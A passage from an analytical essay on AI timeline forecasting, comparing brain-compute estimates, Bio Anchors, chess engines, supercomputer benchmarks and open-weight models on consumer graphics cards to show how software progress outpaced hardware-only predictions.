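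Kurzweil bases his answer about software on the genome, arguing that the brain's design can't contain more information than the genome does. The science writer Matt Ridley, in a review of Kurzweil's later book, puts that information at 25 million bytes. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, or four million for every byte, so Kurzweil concluded that the brain must consist largely of repeated patterns, including about a billion pattern-recognising units in the cortex.

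Kurzweil also denied that he wanted to simulate a brain from the bottom up without understanding it. He expected engineers to study how its parts process information and borrow the methods. In the reply quoted in *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen*, he noted that much of AI had already progressed without significant insight into how the brain does similar things.

The genome argument limits how long the brain's initial design can be, but a short design can still be very hard to find. The design also doesn't include what a person learns. Kurzweil accepted that experience adds a significant amount of information and replied that AI systems can learn too.

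AI Impacts found Allen's argument too qualitative to settle the question. Even if progress is slow and has far to go, a forecaster needs to measure both its speed and the remaining distance to show that it will miss a particular date.

Later events went against Allen's main premise. Developers did not need a scientific theory of human cognition to build language models that converse and write programs. They trained the models on huge amounts of text. Kurzweil had expected engineers to get the software chiefly by scanning brains, which also did not happen. But Allen was right that faster hardware would not supply the software by itself, and developers needed a great deal of computing to produce it.

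### Running a mind and producing one

Developers use training compute to produce a model, and the model uses running compute each time it works. The $1,000 forecasts are about running compute. They predict when a computer at that price will be fast enough to do what a brain does from one second to the next.

OpenAI's language model GPT-3, released in 2020, took far more computation to train than it needs to produce a word. It has 175 billion parameters, so at two operations per parameter, producing a word or part of a word takes about 3.5 × 10^11 operations. Training it took about 10^23 operations, according to Alexander.

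Suppose a $1,000 computer reached 10^15 FLOP/s, which Carlsmith thinks is probably enough to match a brain, and had enough memory to sustain that speed. The table below shows how long several jobs would take on it. Alexander reports that the computing used for leading models grew about 3.6-fold a year from 2020 to 2025, and the third row applies that rate to GPT-3. The last row uses an assumption by Tom Davidson, who published a revised forecasting model in 2023.

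| Job | Operations | Time at 10^15 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Produce one word or part of a word with GPT-3 | 3.5 × 10^11 | A third of a millisecond |
| Train GPT-3 | 10^23 | 3.2 years |
| Train a leading model of 2025 (extrapolated) | 6 × 10^25 | 1,900 years |
| Train a human-level AI with 2020 methods (Davidson's assumption) | 10^36 | 32 trillion years |

This computer could run GPT-3 at almost 2,900 words or parts of words a second, but it would take more than three years to train the model. Hardware that is fast enough to run a mind may therefore be far too slow to train one.

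A human brain, by contrast, learns while it runs. If it performs 10^15 FLOP/s, it does about 6 × 10^23 operations in its first 20 years, about twice as many as it took to train GPT-3. But a baby starts with a brain shaped by evolution, and nobody knows how much computing it would take to find an equally good starting point.

Moravec anticipated the difference between training software and running it. His factory computers would train the software and copy it into many robots. With 1,000 times the power of a robot's own computer and the same price-performance, a factory computer would cost $1 million when the robot's computer cost $1,000.

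Copying a trained model spreads the cost of training over many users. If a model costs $1 billion to train and ten million people use it, each person's share is $100. Moravec's factory computer would still have been small by recent standards. It would do 10^17 operations a second, 1,000 times his estimate for a brain, and would need 19 years to train the 2025 model in the table.

### Biological anchors

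Bio Anchors, a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimates when somebody could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The report uses estimates of the brain, but the brain's speed is only one input. Instead of a fixed $1,000, it considers the total a developer might spend on training, which could grow from year to year.

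Cotra first asked how much computing the training would take with 2020 methods. According to Ahuja and Schmidt's review of part of the report, she used six biological anchors. One is the computing done by all animals' brains during evolution, and another is the computing a human brain does before adulthood. A third uses the size of the genome. The other three assume a neural network about as powerful as a brain and differ in how long its training examples are.

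For those three, the calculation is roughly:

training compute = operations per second × seconds per example × number of examples

The seconds per example are called the horizon, which is how much experience the network needs before its performance can be judged. The horizon is about a second for predicting the next word and might be a year for running a business.

If the network runs at 10^15 FLOP/s and needs 10^12 examples, training takes 10^27 operations with a one-second horizon, about 9 × 10^31 with a one-day horizon, and about 3 × 10^34 with a one-year horizon. The requirement therefore varies by more than seven orders of magnitude with the horizon, while Carlsmith's mechanistic range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s spans four, so the brain's speed is no longer the main source of uncertainty.

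Cotra weighted each anchor and combined them into one probability distribution for the training compute. She then projected the price of computing, developers' willingness to spend, and improvements in training methods. Alexander's earlier essay, *Biological Anchors* (2022), reports her results as a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100.

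An error in estimating the brain's computing power shifts these dates much less than it shifts a $1,000 forecast. Alexander reports that Cotra expected effective compute, which counts both hardware and better methods, to grow about 3.6-fold a year. At that rate, a tenfold error shifts the date by 1.8 years, compared with eight years at Epoch AI's rate for graphics cards.

### Does the brain constrain the date?

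Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). The essay begins with an imaginary 1988 conversation in which Moravec predicts strong AI for about 2010. Yudkowsky argues that later forecasters repeated Moravec's mistake with more elaborate numbers.

He argued that brains and computers use computation so differently that the amount one needs is almost no guide to the amount the other needs. A brain runs on about 20 watts, he noted, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. He also expected researchers to find new methods that would make the calculation irrelevant, and he thought Cotra's dates were too late.

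Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of this criticism was aimed at assumptions the report did not make. He read Cotra's estimates as closer to an upper bound on when transformative AI would arrive than to a claim that developers would build it by training a network the size of a brain. If that expensive method would work by a certain year, a better method could only bring the date forward. In his view, the report gave people with other reasons to expect AI soon no reason to change their minds.

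This reply works for a limit on how late AI might arrive, if enough computing would make the 2020 methods work and computing keeps getting cheaper. It doesn't justify low probabilities for early dates. But according to Alexander, Cotra's model gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as the median forecast of 2026.

Yudkowsky's objection applies more strongly to the $1,000 forecasts, because they leave out the cost of producing the software and so can't even provide a limit. A home computer could match a brain's speed decades before or after somebody trained a program that could use it.

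### The model after six years

In a 2026 review, Alexander finds that Cotra got several difficult predictions right. She expected progress to come from training with more computing, roughly predicted the growth in spending, and closely estimated the price of computing. But forecasts of human-level AI had since moved to between the late 2020s and the 2040s, and he no longer considers her date plausible.

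He relies on a 2025 assessment by John Crox, who compared the assumptions in Cotra's and Davidson's models with data from Epoch AI:

| Growth per year | Assumed in the models | Epoch AI's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency of training methods | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

Most of the error came from Cotra's estimate of how fast methods would improve. She had based it mainly on one study of image recognition, then assumed slower progress to allow for harder tasks. She warned readers that she had spent less time on this estimate than on any other major part of the model. A smaller part came from not accounting for training runs getting longer.

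Alexander puts the gap the model had to cover at about twelve orders of magnitude. Effective compute would cover it in about 22 years if it grew 3.6-fold a year, and in less than 12 if it grew 10.7-fold. When Crox put Epoch's figures into Davidson's model, its date for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030.

The choice of anchor mattered much less. Alexander says that dropping every anchor except a human brain with a horizon of hours to days would barely change the results. This doesn't show that the brain was a good guide, because nobody can compare the estimated training compute with the actual amount until somebody builds human-level AI.

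People still disagree about whether Yudkowsky's prediction of new methods came true. Around 2024, developers began letting models use much more computation while working on a problem, a method called test-time compute. Alexander considers this too small a change to count as the kind of new method Yudkowsky had in mind. Yudkowsky's defenders reply that it explains much of the recent progress and that Cotra's model did not account for it.

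Test-time compute also makes hardware parity harder to define. If a model solves harder problems when it runs for longer, a slow computer might give the same answer as a fast one, but a day later. No single number of operations per second would then mark the point at which the model matches a person.

### What AI could do in 2026

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, rates tasks by how long they take a skilled person and measures the task length at which AI succeeds about half the time. In a 2026 review of METR's results, Alexander wrote that AI could do most tasks that take people seconds, was progressing through those that take hours, and had almost reached those that take a full day. Many of METR's tasks involve programming, which most people can't do, so the best systems outperformed most people on these tasks.

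By the same measure, a system fails about half the tasks at the limit of its range, and a day is short compared with most jobs. Alexander cites a guess by the forecasting group AI Futures that AI would need to handle tasks that take several weeks to several months before it could seriously speed up its own development. METR's tasks are also done on a computer, so they don't test the abilities that Moravec expected machines to acquire last, such as moving around, hand-eye coordination and dealing with people.

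None of these abilities arrived because $1,000 of hardware had matched a brain. When AI was already doing hours of programming work, the RTX 5080 still offered about one-ninetieth of the speed Kurzweil estimated for a brain per $1,000, counting 16-bit matrix operations at its list price. Hardware at $1,000 could meet Moravec's much lower target for several years before that, but the robots he expected had not followed.

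The systems came from data centres. Epoch AI (2026) reported in January that AI companies were building centres that cost tens of billions of dollars each. Even $10 billion is ten million times $1,000, or 23 doublings, which would take 57 years at Epoch's rate for graphics cards. Households could use the results much sooner, either by paying for access or by running smaller models on their own graphics cards, because a company had already paid for the training.

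## Do forecasts about named machines and AI models fare better?

A forecaster can avoid guessing what a brain computes by choosing a target that anyone can test, such as a 1985 supercomputer, the chess machine Deep Blue or the language model GPT-4. For the supercomputer, the formula's forecast is about as accurate as the doubling time it assumes. For Deep Blue and GPT-4, the formula gives dates that are too late, because people wrote better programs that could match them on less powerful hardware.

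### A supercomputer from 1985

In 2011 the computer scientist Jack Dongarra ran Linpack, the equation-solving test he had introduced, on Apple's iPad 2 tablet. insideHPC's *Dongarra Runs LINPACK on the iPad2* (2011) reports that he had tried only one of its two processor cores and expected 1.5 to 1.65 billion FLOP/s from both. That would rival the Cray-2, the world's fastest computer in 1985. The University of Tennessee's *Small and powerful* adds that the tablet would match a four-processor Cray-2, whereas the one that was fastest in 1985 had eight processors.

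Linpack makes this comparison possible because it fixes the amount of work. Solving n equations takes about two-thirds of n³ multiplications and additions, and the tester divides that number by the time taken to get the speed. The two machines solved the same kind of problem but ran different code. In *Anatomy of a globally recursive embedded LINPACK benchmark*, Dongarra and Luszczek (2012) describe a version they wrote from scratch for the iPad 2.

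The iPad cost $499, but other cheap computers had reached this speed earlier. By 2002, shops sold home computers with Pentium 4 processors that had a peak of at least 4 billion 64-bit FLOP/s, and even at half that peak they would have been faster than the iPad.

A Cray-2 cost more than $10 million, so getting the same speed for $1,000 required at least a 10,000-fold improvement, or 13.3 doublings. Nordhaus found a doubling time of 1.2 years for 1980 to 2001. At that rate, 13.3 doublings from 1985 take 16 years, which gives a date of 2001. That is about right, but the test is partly circular because Nordhaus measured the rate over the same years. A forecaster in 1985 who assumed the older rate of one doubling every two years would have predicted 2012, about ten years too late.

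A Cray-2 had about two gigabytes of memory, four times as much as the iPad 2. With 64-bit numbers, that is enough to solve about 16,000 equations at once, compared with about 8,000 on the tablet. Home computers commonly had two gigabytes by around 2007, so a forecast that included memory would have come true about five years later than one based on speed alone. Linpack also works on data already in memory, so it doesn't measure how fast a machine can read from its disks or serve many users, which mattered a great deal to the laboratories that bought supercomputers.

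Scores from different decades can differ because the test has changed. MathWorks' *The LINPACK Benchmark* compares 14 million FLOP/s on a Cray-1 in 1977 with almost 34 quadrillion on China's Tianhe-2 in 2013, or 31 doublings in 36 years. But the 1977 test used only 100 equations, too few for the Cray-1 to approach its peak of about 160 million FLOP/s. The later test lets operators choose a problem large enough to make full use of their computer. Up to 3.5 of the 31 doublings could come from this change in the test.

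### Deep Blue and a mobile phone

Moravec rated Deep Blue at 3 million MIPS for chess, although its general-purpose processors ran at only 1,000 MIPS. A $1,000 computer ran at 500 MIPS in 1998, so at one doubling a year it should have matched Deep Blue after 12.6 doublings, around 2010. Graphics cards reached 3 million MIPS in 2008, if one FLOP/s counts as one instruction per second. Ordinary processors, on which most chess programs ran, still offered only about a sixth of that speed per $1,000 in 2024.

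Much slower computers later played chess as well as Deep Blue had. In 2006 the program Deep Fritz, running on a PC with two processors, beat the world champion Vladimir Kramnik 4–2. In 2009 Pocket Fritz 4, running on a mobile phone, won a tournament in Buenos Aires with nine wins and a draw against strong players.

| Machine | Positions examined per second | Approximate speed (MIPS) |
|---|---|---|
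| Deep Blue, 1997 | 200 million | 3 million (Moravec's chess rating) |
| Deep Fritz on a PC, 2006 | 8 million | 24,000 |
| Pocket Fritz 4 on a phone, 2009 | Under 20,000 | 500 |

The last two speeds are estimates that assume two instructions per cycle on each of the PC's four 3 GHz cores and one per cycle on the phone's 528 MHz processor. By these estimates, the phone was about as fast as Moravec's $1,000 computer of 1998, although his curve required 12.6 doublings in speed.

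Moravec's own chart of chess ratings shows how much of the improvement came from software. By his figures, programs rose from a rating of about 800 in 1956 to over 2,700 in 1997, while the number of move sequences they could explore grew ten-million-fold. If all of that gain came from speed, each doubling added about 80 points. Pocket Fritz examined 10,000 times fewer positions than Deep Blue, a difference of about 13 doublings, so it would have played at about 1,600, the level of an ordinary club player. Its results in Buenos Aires corresponded to a rating of about 2,900. Ten games are too few for an exact rating but enough to rule out 1,600. The newer programs dropped hopeless lines of play sooner and judged positions better.

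This undermines Moravec's use of Deep Blue to support his figure for the brain. His argument relied on a guess that Kasparov used his brain at 1/30 efficiency for chess. Applying the same guess to Deep Fritz gives 720,000 MIPS for the brain, and applying it to the phone gives 15,000, if we accept that the phone played at champion level. Brains did not change between 1997 and 2009, so Deep Blue's rating is evidence about the chess programs of 1997, not about the brain. Moravec's retina calculation has a similar weakness, since it relies on the 100 instructions that vision programs of the 1990s needed to detect an edge.

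Moravec's other prediction from Deep Blue, that machines would begin matching people in more common skills once general-purpose computers passed its specialised speed, did better. In 2012 a neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Its developers had trained it on two gaming cards of a type that had launched at $499, with a combined peak of about 3.2 trillion FLOP/s, almost exactly Deep Blue's rating. One case could be a coincidence, and the developers also needed more than a million labelled photographs.

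### GPT-4 on a gaming card

People who run AI at home usually use open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. In August 2025 Epoch AI measured how long it took open models that fit on one gaming card to match scores first reached by the best models. The largest such card was NVIDIA's RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500 at the time but well over that by late 2026.

Epoch worked out how large a model each card could hold. It assumed users store the parameters at about 4 bits each, which takes 0.54 bytes per parameter with overheads. It set aside 6.6 gibibytes for an 8,000-token conversation (a token is a word or part of a word) and another 2 gibibytes for other software. That left room for about 27 billion parameters on the older RTX 4090 and 40 billion on the RTX 5090. Epoch then fitted one trend line to the best models of any size and another to the best models that fitted on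 a card, and measured the average distance between the lines.

| Measure | What it tests | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 7.4 months |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning in many subjects | 7.3 months |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A combination of tests, including the two above | 6.3 months |
| LM Arena | Users' votes between two models' answers | 12.4 months |

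Epoch's data also show when models that run on a gaming card matched GPT-4. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 31 percent on GPQA-Diamond, a science test, and 1,275 points on LM Arena. Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium, with 14 billion parameters, passed the GPQA-Diamond score ten months later, and Google's Gemma 2, with 27 billion, passed the Arena score after twelve months. The GPQA-Diamond result is weak evidence because each question has four possible answers, so guessing gives 25 percent. The Arena result is better evidence that a gaming card could run a model at GPT-4's level by mid-2024.

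A forecaster who considered only hardware would have given a much later date. Epoch lists GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion parameters, though OpenAI has not published the number. At 0.54 bytes each, the parameters need about 970 gigabytes, which is 40 times the memory of an RTX 4090, or 5.3 doublings. Memory per dollar in data-centre chips has doubled about every eight years. At that rate, a card of the same price could hold GPT-4 in about 2066. Even if memory improved as fast as the arithmetic speed of graphics cards, the date would be 2036.

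With a budget of $1,000, the lag is longer. By Epoch's method, the RTX 5080, which lists for $999, can hold a model of about 12 billion parameters. Among models that fit, Meta's Llama 3 8B came within a point of GPT-4's science score in April 2024, and LG's EXAONE Deep 7.8B doubled GPT-4's score in March 2025, 21 months after GPT-4. But none of the models in Epoch's data that would fit had matched GPT-4 on LM Arena. The best scored 1,225 points, which means users would prefer its answer to GPT-4's about 43 percent of the time.

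Longer conversations also reduce the size of the model a card can hold. Models that reason at length before answering can produce 20,000 tokens, which would take 15 gibibytes of working memory instead of 6.6 and leave an RTX 5090 with room for about 25 billion parameters rather than 40 billion. But Epoch counted only models that fit entirely on the card. Users can run larger models by moving some parameters to the computer's main memory if they accept slower answers.

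Epoch AI's newer figures cover open models of any size, many of which need a server. Its *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Epoch describes the 2026 gap as about equal to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The Hugging Face community article *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) tracks the best open model that can run on the most expensive MacBook Pro. From May 2024 to May 2026, the laptop's memory stayed at 128 gigabytes and its memory bandwidth grew by about half. Over the same period, the best model's score on the Artificial Analysis index rose from 10 to 47. By then, a 27-billion-parameter model small enough to run on an RTX 5090 scored 46.

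The article concludes that "intelligence" doubled every 10.7 months, but a score of 40 doesn't mean twice as much intelligence as 20. The scores also come from full-precision versions running on servers, and by the article's estimate, compressing a model to 4 bits usually lowers its score by one to three points. Neither objection undermines the main finding, because most of the increase came while the hardware hardly changed.

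### The price of a fixed score

Falling prices for online AI services give another way to separate the effects of hardware and software. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated the cost of running whole benchmarks on different models between April 2024 and late 2025. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used by the lowest price available. Measuring the cost of whole benchmarks matters because a reasoning model may cost less per token but produce many more tokens.

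For models that offered the best score for their price, the cost of a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. Hardware price-performance has improved about 1.4-fold a year, so hardware improvements account for only a seventh to a fifth of the fall on a logarithmic scale.

Some of the rest may come from competition, as sellers accept lower profits. To reduce that effect, the researchers looked at open-weight models, which any company can offer, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. That left a gain of about threefold a year. They attributed it to algorithmic progress, meaning methods that get the same result from less computation. The table shows how long a thousandfold fall in cost would take at each rate.

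| Source of the fall in cost | Improvement per year | Time for a thousandfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 1.4-fold | 21 years |
| Better methods | 3-fold | 6.3 years |
| Hardware and better methods together | 4.2-fold | 4.8 years |
| All causes, lower estimate | 5-fold | 4.3 years |
| All causes, higher estimate | 10-fold | 3 years |

These rates average very different cases. On GPQA-Diamond, the price of scoring in the highest range fell 31-fold a year, while the price of scoring in the lowest range fell only 1.7-fold. When Gundlach and colleagues included models that were not the best value, the falls were smaller by almost a factor of two. For SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, they had only 21 prices, and the results were consistent with no progress.

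Measurements on computers that people own also suggest that models improved faster than hardware. *Intelligence per Watt* (2025) compared small local models with leading ones on single questions and requests, and the local models won or tied on 23.2 percent in 2023 and 71.3 percent in 2025. Accuracy per watt rose 5.3-fold over the same period. Gundlach and colleagues attribute a 3.1-fold gain to the models with the hardware held constant, which leaves about 1.7-fold for the hardware.

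The falling price applies to a fixed level of performance. Gundlach and colleagues found that the total cost of running benchmarks stayed flat or rose, because new models were larger and reasoned for longer. A forecast that a $1,000 computer will match GPT-4 therefore differs from a forecast that it will match the best AI, because the best AI keeps improving.

### Equal scores and equal usefulness

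Developers can tune small models to well-known tests, so a small model may match a large one's score without matching it in everyday work. Epoch warned that this could make the real lag longer than it measured. Its results are consistent with this, since the lag was about seven months on the question-and-answer tests but more than twelve months in users' votes.

A forum post, *How far behind are open models?*, offers a more direct check by comparing open and closed models on nine public tests and eight private ones, whose questions are secret. Open models were roughly four to six months behind on the public tests and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. Tuning would produce this pattern, but so would private tests that cover skills in which open models are weaker.

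Small models can also catch up with larger ones in one skill but not another. In a conference talk, *The Desktop Frontier*, Osman (2026) said that Qwen 3.6, with 27 billion parameters, beats an earlier Qwen model with 397 billion. The published version notes that the newer model is ahead on some coding tests, while the larger one still does better on several tests of knowledge and reasoning. A household could therefore replace the larger model with the smaller one for programming help, but perhaps not for looking up facts.

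Even large open models may be less useful than their scores suggest. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open reasoning model, in January 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025), it matched the performance of OpenAI's o1. Yet Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an industry newsletter, that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. That is surely an exaggeration, but it is reasonable to separate the date a model matches a score from the date people can rely on it. The same writers think the open models of mid-2026 can do many of the coding tasks that people pay for.

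### Adding software to the formula

The standard formula keeps C, the computing that the target needs, at its original value. If better methods halve C every S years while price-performance doubles every T years, the gap shrinks from both ends:

wait = log2(C / P0) / (1/T + 1/S)

Hardware that improves 1.4-fold a year improves twofold every 2.1 years (T), and methods that improve threefold a year improve twofold every 0.63 years (S). Together they close a gap of ten doublings in 4.8 years, compared with almost 21 years for hardware alone.

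Leaving out S usually makes a forecast too late. Anyone who has the original program can run it once cheap hardware is fast enough, and better methods can only reduce the hardware needed. But the program has to be available, and OpenAI has not released GPT-4's parameters, so a household could not run it even on a sufficiently large computer.

Forecasts about machines and models can still be too early. The forecaster may assume that hardware improves faster than it does, or ignore a shortage that raises prices. It would also be a mistake to apply the 31-fold yearly fall to every later year, because Gundlach and colleagues found much slower falls at lower levels of performance.

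S can also refer to training rather than running. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year, and the title of a forum post, *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, suggests the rate might be ten times as high. A model that takes little compute to train may still take a lot to run if it reasons for a long time, so a forecast about a home computer can't use either figure directly.

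Nobody can measure S for a brain, because no program yet does everything a brain does and so there is no starting value of C to track as programmers improve their methods. Kurzweil could lower his estimate of the brain when his date passed, but GPT-4's answers to a fixed set of questions stay the same. Artificial Analysis changed its index of model scores twice between 2024 and 2026, so a forecaster who uses it has to name the version.

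In his talk, Osman says he expects a model as capable as GLM 5.2, a large open model, to run on a single RTX 5090 by late 2027. GLM 5.2 has 744 billion parameters, and the card has room for about 40 billion, so developers would have to shrink the model about 19-fold. Osman cites a study of 51 open models in which the number of parameters needed for a given performance halved every three and a half months. At that rate, a 19-fold reduction takes about 15 months, and he allows 17 or 18. If the model stayed the same size and only memory per dollar improved, the date would be about 2055.

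Osman's company helps customers run AI on their own hardware, which gives him a reason to be optimistic. The study did not cover the long programming tasks that people now give to such models. Osman also did not name a test for "as capable as". If the pattern in the forum post holds, the choice between a public and a private test could change the date by about four months.
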